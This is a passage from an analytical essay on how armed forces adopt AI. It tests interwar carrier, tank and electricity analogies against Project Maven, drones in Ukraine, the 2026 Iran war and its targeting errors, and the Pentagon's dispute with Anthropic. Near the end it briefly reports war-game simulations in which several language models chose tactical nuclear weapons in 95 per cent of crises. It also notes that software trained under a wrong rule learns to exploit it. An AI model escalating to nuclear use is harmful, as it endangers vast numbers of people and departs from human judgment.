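Horowitz's example of an easy adoption is Project Maven. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, founded it in April 2017 with the memo *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (Department of Defense, 2017). The team's first task was to apply computer vision to drone video from the campaign against Islamic State, and to add the results to existing military systems in 90-day sprints. Allen (2017) explains that outside experts had advised the department to start with a narrow, data-rich problem where an occasional failure would not be disastrous. Analysts were also spending their days counting cars and people on screens and typing the totals into spreadsheets, and most of the sensor data went unseen. The project began with six people, none of them an AI expert. People labelled more than 150,000 images for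 the first training sets, and the first algorithms reached analysts in December, at a cost of about $70 million.

No one's status in the armed forces depended on counting cars, and Allen expected the analysts to move on to more valuable work. Horowitz therefore classes Maven as a sustaining technology, one that helps an organization do its existing work better.

Horowitz's contrasting case is drone swarms. An air force might replace a small number of expensive fighters, each flown by a highly trained pilot, with many cheap drones and one person overseeing a group of them. This is technically difficult because a swarm has to reorganize itself as the enemy shoots parts of it down. The change would also undo a preference for quality over quantity that goes back to the Second World War, and it could alter which jobs lead to high command. Horowitz notes that the US Air Force, which fighter pilots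 dominate, had been hesitant about uncrewed aircraft. He follows Rosen in expecting that armed forces will have to promote people who understand both operations and algorithms.

He was probably right that Maven threatened nobody's status, but it was not easy to adopt. Allen reported strong praise from its military users in 2017, but Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's history of the project, reports that special operators in Somalia, where it was first deployed, found the software useless and disconnected it. With a contractor's help, they eventually got some value from it, but more than half of its detections were still wrong. Google, one of the main suppliers, chose not to renew its contract after its employees protested in 2018. Manson (2026), in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare [Book excerpt]*, says that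 Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who led the project, faced five years of controversy and resistance, some of it from his own team.

Horowitz's article is consistent with part of this, because he says that senior officers' trust in a technology depends on whether it works predictably. But the sustaining label fits only Maven's first form. Manson found that Cukor and his backers intended from the start to use AI to help choose targets. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing Maven for that purpose in 2020, and by 2026 Maven was reportedly supporting American forces in the war with Iran.

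Horowitz's example of resistance is the US Navy's carrier drone. The experimental X-47B could take off from a carrier and land on it autonomously, and an armed, stealthy successor looked possible. The Pentagon debated for more than a year whether to build a stealthy bomber or a lightly armed scout, then asked instead for an uncrewed tanker to refuel crewed fighters (Breaking Defense, *Good-Bye, UCLASS; Hello, Unmanned Tanker, More F-35Cs In 2017 Budget*, 2016). The tanker is now called the MQ-25. Horowitz attributes the failure to fund the armed drone to bureaucratic politics and suggests that people may one day see the decision as an early sign of American decline.

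Robert Work, the founder of Maven, made that decision, having co-written a report in favour of uncrewed combat aircraft in 2007. He told Aerospace America that he had asked officials what the fleet needed most, and they had said stealth. Buying the crewed F-35C faster would provide it sooner than developing a new drone. The budget could not cover both, but an uncrewed tanker was affordable, would free other fighters from refuelling duty and would get the navy used to operating uncrewed aircraft from carriers.

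Work was defending his own decision, but he is hard to cast as a conservative protecting pilots. His account gives Horowitz some support, because he recalls that the navy itself had wanted a drone that stayed apart from its crewed aircraft. Kuo's history of the British tank forces is also a reason not to treat every reluctance to replace older capabilities as a failure. The tanker's schedule is harder to defend. Work expected to have the tanker relatively quickly and thought a target of 2026 too slow, but the first production contract came only in September 2026, with fleet integration planned for 2029, according to Naval News' *U.S. Navy and Boeing Ink First Production Contract for MQ-25A Stingray* (2026). The Langley was also a modest start, but the navy had learned a great deal from it within six years of its commissioning.

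### Electricity as the better comparison

The strongest objection concerns the choice of historical case. In *Engines of power* (2023), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, and Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind point out that scholars routinely compare AI to electricity but then analyse it with theories built on carriers and nuclear weapons. A carrier has a limited set of uses, and a navy that has learned to operate one has largely adopted the innovation. Ding and Dafoe argue that even aircraft are not a general-purpose technology, because aircraft engines kept improving but had a limited range of applications. As a rough test, they note that general-purpose technologies tend to produce words like "electrification" and "computerization".

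They argue that such technologies affect military power in three ways that carriers did not. First, their effects are broad. Writers in the 1880s and 1890s expected electricity to produce war-winning weapons, such as destructive rays, but its main contributions were searchlights, telephones, radio and the electrical control of guns. Few people predicted these because electricity had so many possible uses and each depended on other inventions.

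The effects are also delayed. American factories did not electrify on a large scale until the 1920s, four decades after the dynamo and the light bulb. Armed forces were similarly slow. The US Navy could have begun adopting radio in 1899 but took another 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship.

Finally, part of the effect comes through industrial productivity. Once each machine had its own electric motor, manufacturers could rearrange their factories for mass production. Ding and Dafoe connect this to American output in the Second World War, when the country built more than 250,000 aircraft. Studies of doctrine tend to leave out industrial productivity, although it accounts for much of the gap in carriers after 1942.

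A general-purpose technology has far more civilian uses than military ones, so civilian industry leads its development, and armed forces depend on that industry for people and equipment. Shortly before 1914, the US Army paid its electrician-sergeants roughly $40 a month, while civilian employers offered about $100 for similar skills. The army's coastal forts ran on direct current while industry was moving to alternating current, but the cost of separate systems eventually pushed the army to switch too. Ding and Dafoe conclude that the militaries with the best links to a strong civilian industry gain the most from such a technology.

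They test this on Britain and Russia. Russia's electrical industry was weak, and the country's electricity output per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. The Russian military tried to make up for this by training scientists and subsidizing firms. Its successes included advanced electric mines and the jamming of Japanese battleships' radio in 1904, but it could not electrify as a whole. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones and a few Morse machines. The Germans had access to Russian marching orders and took 100,000 prisoners.

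Submarines serve as the control because they appeared in the same period and were also disruptive, but had few other uses and needed only a small pool of specialists. Russia came much closer to Britain in submarines than in electricity. It launched the first minelaying submarine in 1912, and in the Baltic its Bars-class boats sank eight merchant ships in 1916 and 1917, while British submarines there sank 15 over the whole war. Ding and Dafoe reason that if poverty or a backward military culture explained Russia's trouble with electricity, it should have had as much trouble with submarines.

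That inference is weaker than it looks because the comparison does not hold organization constant. The most dramatic electrical failure was in the army, while the submarines belonged to the navy. Jamming the Japanese battleships was also a success in naval warfare. And it is easier for a poor country to crew a few dozen submarines well than to equip an army of millions, whether or not the equipment uses a general-purpose technology. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge the limits of a single case. The evidence that electrification was broad and slow is much better than the evidence about who gained from it.

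### How far the two accounts conflict

Ding and Dafoe present their argument as a correction to Horowitz, who wrote that commercial AI could narrow "the gap in military capabilities" between the United States, China and others. They expect a general-purpose technology to reinforce the existing balance when the leading militaries also have the strongest civilian industries. But Horowitz was describing one of two scenarios, and Ding and Dafoe acknowledge in a footnote that he also considered computing costs that only the richest could afford. Horowitz also asks how soon a rival can get a useful algorithm, while Ding and Dafoe say a military has adopted a technology only when it uses it across many functions. By their standard, buying one dynamo is not electrification. Both could be right about the same country if it copied individual systems within months but took decades to use AI throughout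 its forces.

Horowitz disagrees with Ding and Dafoe about what holds a military back. He worries most about organizations that are too successful to change, which puts the United States at greatest risk. Ding and Dafoe worry about a shortage of engineers and infrastructure, which the United States has less reason to fear. Their theory is of little help in analyzing the contest that concerns Horowitz most, because by his account the United States and China were the two countries furthest ahead in AI. If both have a strong industrial base, differences in organization could again decide between them. Ding and Dafoe's own evidence includes such a case, since the US Navy took 15 years to adopt radio and American industry was not the obstacle.

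The two accounts also differ on timing. Ding and Dafoe add electricity's four-decade lag to the deep-learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s and suggest that the gestation period could last until around the 2050s. The date is only illustrative, because their theory doesn't fix the length of the lag. Software doesn't require rewiring every factory, though it does require trained people and changed routines. Maven reached every branch of the US military within nine years, but by their standard, adopting one platform is closer to installing a dynamo than to electrification.

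The carrier and electricity analogies overlap more than the article implies, because two of the three interwar cases partly involved applications of electricity. German tank radios and British radar both came decades after the first electrical industries. Ding and Dafoe count radar among electricity's late military applications, though they date its emergence to the 1940s, and Britain's Chain Home radar network had been running since 1938. The interwar lesson may therefore apply well to a single AI application among countries that can all build it, as Britain and Germany could both build radar, while the electricity case is a better guide to which countries can build many applications.

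### What carriers can still teach

Daniels, whose 2023 article compares AI directly with carrier aviation, accepts much of the objection but still finds the case useful. He uses the idea of a revolution in military affairs, which he had already applied to AI in *The AI "Revolution in Military Affairs"* (2022). There he found rapid if uneven technical progress but almost no change in how the United States or China planned to fight or organized their forces. Horowitz had said much the same in 2018.

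One of Daniels's lessons is to experiment against a specific opponent. American officers had treated Japan as the main rival in the Pacific since about 1905, and he wants planners to test AI against Chinese capabilities in the same way. He warns that war games will give misleading results if their designers assume AI performs consistently. A game as realistic as those at Newport would have had to treat most of Maven's early detections as false. Another lesson is that someone has to maneuver within the bureaucracy as Moffett did. Daniels also acknowledges the role of luck, since the losses at Pearl Harbor arguably forced the US Navy to rely on carriers.

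Daniels finds the carrier case reassuring because, in his telling, the dominant military power kept its position through a revolution. Horowitz sees a warning in the same history. He treats Britain as the dominant navy and the United States as a rising one with less invested in battleships. Neither description fits well, because the two navies had equal treaty limits on carriers and similar faith in battleships. The case is therefore poor evidence about whether leading powers adapt.

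The limits Daniels places on the analogy are more persuasive than his reassurance. Carriers changed one kind of warfare, while AI has uses in every service, so he expects any near-term revolution to come from a particular combination, such as AI with cyber operations. An application that works in one setting may fail in another, so it is harder to generalize from a successful exercise. Moffett's bureau belonged to the service that would use the aircraft, whereas the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office sits at the policy level, above the services that Daniels expects to develop most of the military applications. Companies and universities, not the armed forces, lead the underlying research, and the Pentagon's purchasing methods make it hard to keep up with them. On this last point Daniels is close to Ding and Dafoe. The US Navy could learn to use carriers largely through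 its own games and exercises, but no armed force can train a country's AI engineers by itself.

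## The analogy since 2024: Ukraine, Iran and general-purpose models

Since 2024, prominent officers and officials have used the interwar cases to argue for specific reforms. *America Isn't Ready for the Wars of the Future* (Milley and Schmidt, 2024), an essay in Foreign Affairs, repeats the standard argument about the blitzkrieg. Mark Milley chaired the US Joint Chiefs of Staff until 2023, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, has long invested in defence technology companies. They think wars favour whoever can invent, adapt and adopt new technology fastest, an ability Schmidt calls "innovation power". They want the Pentagon to sign shorter contracts with a wider range of companies and to let small, mobile units make more of their own decisions.

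Frieser's history of 1940 undermines part of this, since he found that Germany had no prepared doctrine of lightning war. Milley and Schmidt's own account of the later war also suggests that being early mattered less than they imply. They write that the Allies came close to defeat but then developed similar methods, used massive air power and won.

*Interwar Mechanization to Transformative Robotization*, by the US Army historian O'Donnell (2025), compares ground robots with interwar tanks. Between 1923 and 1943, the army and American industry developed 51 light and 38 medium tank variants. A 1920 law had put tanks under the infantry, and nobody settled what else they were for. The resulting light tanks were fast but no match for German tanks and anti-tank guns. O'Donnell sees the same uncertainty about robots, because the army has not decided which units should have them or how much autonomy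 to allow. She recommends starting from a clear tactical problem and experimenting quickly, but also defends the army's deliberate pace as a safeguard against fielding robots that do not work. That caution is closer to Kuo's work on harmful innovation than to Milley and Schmidt's views.

Iain MacGillivray, a speechwriter for the chief of the Australian army, uses the period as a warning in *The Tragedy of Interwar Thinking*, published in National Security Journal. By "interwar thinking" he means the belief that the next war will be short and distant, and that a new machine will decide it. He cites Stephen Biddle's comparison with 1943, when Germany lost 122 per cent of the tanks it had started with, yet nobody concluded that tanks were obsolete. Writers can use the interwar period to argue for either haste or patience, depending on which army they have in mind.

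### Feedback from combat

Interwar planners had little combat evidence. American carrier officers relied on war games and exercises, and British tank officers could blame a bad exercise result on the umpires. Russia and Ukraine have had years of daily combat results. Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, argues that this has made them adapt faster than Western forces, and that the American problem is institutional rather than technological.

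Ruzic's main example is the Lancet, a Russian loitering munition, which is a small drone that circles over an area and then dives into a target. Each one costs $30,000 to $35,000. Russia claims that 77.7 per cent of them had hit their targets by mid-2024. Open-source trackers, chiefly LostArmour, counted roughly 2,800 strikes over the same period. Despite sanctions, the manufacturer, ZALA, has kept improving the Lancet with smuggled Western parts. He writes that when operators report that its range is too short or its warhead too weak, the engineers respond within weeks. He contrasts this with Western programmes that take five to ten years to go from concept to deployment. Elsewhere he puts adversaries' adaptation cycles at six to 18 months, so the figure of weeks probably applies to modifications and not to new weapons.

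He wants the Pentagon to judge weapons by cost per effect. A $30 million Reaper drone that destroys 100 targets costs $300,000 per target, while a $30,000 munition that destroys one target costs a tenth as much. This assumes that every munition succeeds. At the hit rate Russia claims for the Lancet, the cost per hit would be about $39,000, still far below the Reaper's. But Lancets also need a reconnaissance drone to find their targets, while the Reaper does both surveillance and strikes. The measure also treats all targets as equally important.

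Ruzic believes that constraints forced Russia to make better choices. Kuo found nearly the opposite in interwar Britain, where an overstretched army bet on tanks that could not fight alone. Ruzic concedes that scarcity can weaken a force, and says that the useful constraints are those that push it towards speed and low cost. The speed of feedback may better explain the difference. The British army could keep a mistaken idea for years because no enemy was exploiting it, whereas Russia can see the same day that a Lancet drone has failed against Ukrainian jamming.

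Ukraine has gone further than Russia in bringing civilians into this process. Its Brave1 programme moves commercial technology into combat within weeks, and software developers work close to the units that use their products. One result is the Bumblebee, a Schmidt-funded drone that can steer itself through the last part of an attack. It had flown more than 1,000 combat missions by spring 2025. Ruzic doubts that a country at peace could reproduce the whole system, because people accept its risks only when their country's survival is at stake. He recommends that the United States set up permanent arrangements to test weapons in Ukraine, with ethical reviews taking 72 hours instead of six months.

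The wars therefore weaken the analogy for Russia and Ukraine, which fit Rosen's account of wartime innovation better than his account of peacetime innovation. In the war in Ukraine, the United States and China are still closer to the interwar position because they are watching other countries fight, so Murray's warning about preconceptions among the observers of 1904 and 1905 applies to them.

Analysts disagree about what the drones in Ukraine show. Six months before Ruzic's article, Salinas and LeVay (2026), in *Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver?*, argued that drones dominate there largely because Russia is bad at combined arms. They start from the historian Jeremy Black's remark that the age of cavalry was an age of bad infantry. In their account, knights did well in medieval Europe because states could no longer pay for drilled foot soldiers, and Swiss pikemen later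 beat them without any new technology. In 2022 Russian columns outran their supplies on the way to Kyiv, infantry failed to protect the tanks, and the air force gave little support. The front then froze, and drone operators could work from fixed positions against stationary troops. They argue that an army that moved quickly and controlled the air would drive those operators out, so drones would be dangerous to it but not decisive.

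This revised Salinas and LeVay's bolder claims from 2025, and they admit they may be judging Russia by a Western preference for manoeuvre. The order of events supports them, because the drive on Kyiv failed before the front became static. But constant observation from the air may now be helping to keep it static, and Russian failings alone cannot explain why Ukraine has not broken through either. Biddle's explanation of the 1991 Gulf War, in which new weapons and poor skills made each other's effects worse, seems to fit best. Nobody has yet tested large numbers of small drones against an army that has air superiority and is good at combined arms.

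### Maven and the tempo of targeting

The United States stopped being only an observer on 28 February 2026, when it and Israel began bombing Iran. American planners used the Maven Smart System, the Palantir software that grew out of Project Maven. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the system combined radar, satellite, drone and communications data into a single picture, identified the unit best placed to strike each target, and generated courses of action that included directions of attack and munitions. Maven did on a much larger scale what Fighter Command's filter and operations rooms had done with telephones and map tables. Large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, scanned and summarized documents for Maven.

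The defence analyst John Arquilla, in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (August 2026), thinks the US Air Force used AI mainly to bomb faster. The Air Force's Dragon initiative has a goal of 1,000 targets an hour, which would leave less than four seconds for each. In the opening weeks of the Iran war, American and Israeli forces hit around 500 a day, or one every three minutes. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives similar totals of more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 after a month.

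Those three minutes are the average interval between strikes, though Arquilla treats them as the time available to consider each target. Many people review targets at the same time, and the military had listed many of the fixed ones long before the war. His figures show that the pace was very high, but not how long anyone spent on a particular decision.

He illustrates the danger of that pace with the campaign's worst known error, a first-day strike that destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, next to a Revolutionary Guard base. O'Connor reports 156 civilian deaths, including 120 children, while The Intercept (2026) reported at least 175 deaths. Arquilla writes that people blamed AI for using data from before the school opened, and that no one checked the latest satellite images.

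Most reporting supports the second half of that account better than the first. Two officials told The Intercept that the military's preliminary investigation had found a targeting error, and one said that another defence agency had supplied long-outdated coordinates. The building had once been part of the base but was fenced off some time between 2013 and 2016, according to Defense One (2026). A Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also pointed to an intelligence error. Former officers told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that the base was probably on a list compiled by people over decades. Analysts had missed new walls and a separate entrance, and even an internet search could have turned up the school. Software that compares satellite images might have caught the mistake, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for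 such a check.

In July, three of CNN's sources gave an account that puts more of the blame on haste. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), they said that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts about old intelligence, and that officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to recheck it. If they are right, the system held some of the information needed to prevent the strike, and people overrode it. O'Connor notes that other reports also cite over-reliance on AI, and the Pentagon had still not released its findings in late November. Arquilla therefore has reasonable evidence that haste contributed to the deaths, but much weaker evidence that AI chose the school or introduced the old data.

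By July, the American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, had reportedly told Washington that his list of targets was mostly exhausted. But in November, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, and few tankers would risk passing through the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory.

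Rosen described this problem in wartime innovation, where a force learns only about what it has decided to measure. It also makes the Air Corps's untested bombing doctrine a closer parallel to Maven in Iran than the carrier or the panzer division. Arquilla traces the Air Force's hopes for AI back to Billy Mitchell, the American general who claimed in the 1920s that bombers could shut down a country's industry. He doubts that better targeting could have won this war, since few bombing campaigns have succeeded alone, so the result is weak evidence about AI's value in other kinds of operation.

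He is more hopeful about AI that supports troops, and cites Ukrainian drones that finish an attack themselves when jamming cuts the link to the operator. He also describes a 2019 war game at Fort Benning in which a small defending force, with AI managing all its reconnaissance, beat a much larger attacker. A single game is weak evidence, but unlike the goal of 1,000 targets an hour, both examples start from a specific problem that soldiers already had, as Murray recommended.

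### Who can get the models, and on whose terms

Horowitz's two scenarios from 2018, one commercial and one secret and military, concerned narrow systems. The general-purpose models of 2026 come from companies, some of which publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

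Three months is very short compared with the five to ten years a typical weapons programme takes. For the models themselves, such a short lag fits Horowitz's commercial scenario, in which moving first brings little lasting advantage. Many armed forces could not absorb a new model before its open equivalent appeared. But the calculation covers only models that the public can use, and benchmark scores do not measure performance in war. A force that downloads Kimi does not get Maven's sensor feeds, target lists or trained users. Those parts are closer to Horowitz's other scenario, because they have no civilian counterpart and governments keep them secret. A country might therefore catch up in models within months but remain far behind in using them, as Ding and Dafoe would expect if it lacked engineers and infrastructure.

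The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic raises a problem that neither scenario covered. Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026). *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), from the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional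 retaliation for the company's speech.

The United States had fallen out with a supplier whose AI model it was using in a war. The Royal Navy had similarly depended on the RAF for its aircraft. But a company that hosts a model can change it or attach conditions to its use, whereas an aircraft stays the same after delivery.

An open-weight model would remove that dependence, because the developer cannot alter or withdraw a copy that someone else is running. But if the Pentagon insisted on an American one, it would be about six months behind the best closed models by Raschka's estimate, and further behind than a rival using Kimi. The Pentagon can also turn to other companies, and in August 2026 it added a version of ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, its platform for general staff work. In Horowitz's secret military scenario, the government would avoid the dependence by controlling the technology itself,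 but it would have to match the companies' spending and research staff.

Horowitz sounded more worried about the United States during the Iran war. OODA Loop's *Iran Is Teaching Us Something About the American War Machine* quotes him from an opinion piece on drones and cheap weapons: "Danger lights should be flashing for a great power like the United States." He added that history is full of great powers that thought their armed forces were the best in the world until someone beat them, which continues his 2018 warning about the Royal Navy. But Iran did much of its damage with drones, mines and attacks on tankers, so the war is better evidence for the spread of cheap weapons than for the spread of advanced AI.

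### Machines that draft the plans

In all the interwar cases, people worked out how to use the machines. Reeves found a way to launch more aircraft, and Dowding's staff found a way to turn radar reports into orders. General-purpose models might do some of that work. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) starts from a 2025 Air Force experiment and considers what would happen to a military headquarters if models did this work.

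The experiment, DASH 3, took place at an Air Force centre in downtown Las Vegas. Henley explains in the Air Force's own account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, that six industry teams and one in-house team worked with American, Canadian and British operators in a simulated battle. Their software had to produce courses of action, which are sequences of steps to carry out a commander's intent. A typical problem was how to get a bomber to its target with the refuelling, reconnaissance and jamming it would need. The software took less than a minute, while people typically took about 19 minutes. The best tool's solutions were viable and tactically valid 97 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for the solutions people produced.

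The comparison is between the best of several tools and typical human work, and Henley does not give the other tools' scores or say who judged the plans. Richards and Arrington add that the vendor of the winning tool had cleaned and standardized the data beforehand, and that the sprint lasted two weeks. The simulation could not fully include weather, so the organizers added closed airfields and delays by hand. One operator described some of the output as about an 80 per cent solution, good enough to start from but not to use unchanged. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* describes an earlier sprint with a different task. In that sprint, the software was only about as accurate as people, though two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to some 20 problems in an hour.

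The gain in speed is large even with these limits, and the Pentagon has moved beyond experiments. In June 2026 it launched Agent Network, which continuously scans intelligence and gives commanders options within seconds, while people still select the targets.

None of this yet amounts to inventing an operational concept. The software in DASH 3 arranged known aircraft and weapons to meet a commander's goal, whereas the students at Newport discovered something more basic about how carriers fight. AI might find ideas of that kind by playing through a war many times. Milley and Schmidt expect it to simulate different approaches thousands of times, and they report that China has built an AI commander for virtual war games. On a smaller scale, a program called Falco learned air combat partly by practising against itself, and in 2020 it beat an elite F-16 pilot in all five of their simulated fights.

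The quality of such ideas would depend on the simulation, and the Newport staff had to keep correcting theirs. A program that plays thousands of games under a wrong rule will get very good at exploiting it. Arquilla describes a related problem. Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran 21 simulated crises with Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2, and the models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of them. Newer models may behave differently, but someone would still have to decide whether a surprising strategy was an insight or a product of the game.

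That judgment takes experience, which officers gain partly through staff work. The games at Newport produced ideas about how to use carriers and also officers who understood them. If software drafts the plans, an armed force may need fewer junior planners and later have fewer senior ones who can spot a draft's flaws. Rosen's theory that innovation waits for a generation of specialists to rise through the ranks would apply less to drafting plans but just as much to checking them.

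Richards and Arrington want smaller headquarters, which could disperse more easily and would be harder for an enemy to detect. They would cut the sections that produce information and largely keep the people who coordinate it and are accountable for the result. They also warn that a small staff may not cope when a network fails or a section chief dies. In Kuo's account, the British army took a similar risk when it let its older skills decline. Richards and Arrington propose trying the idea in a single headquarters first. The Pentagon could reverse that trial far more easily than a cut in planning staffs across the armed forces.
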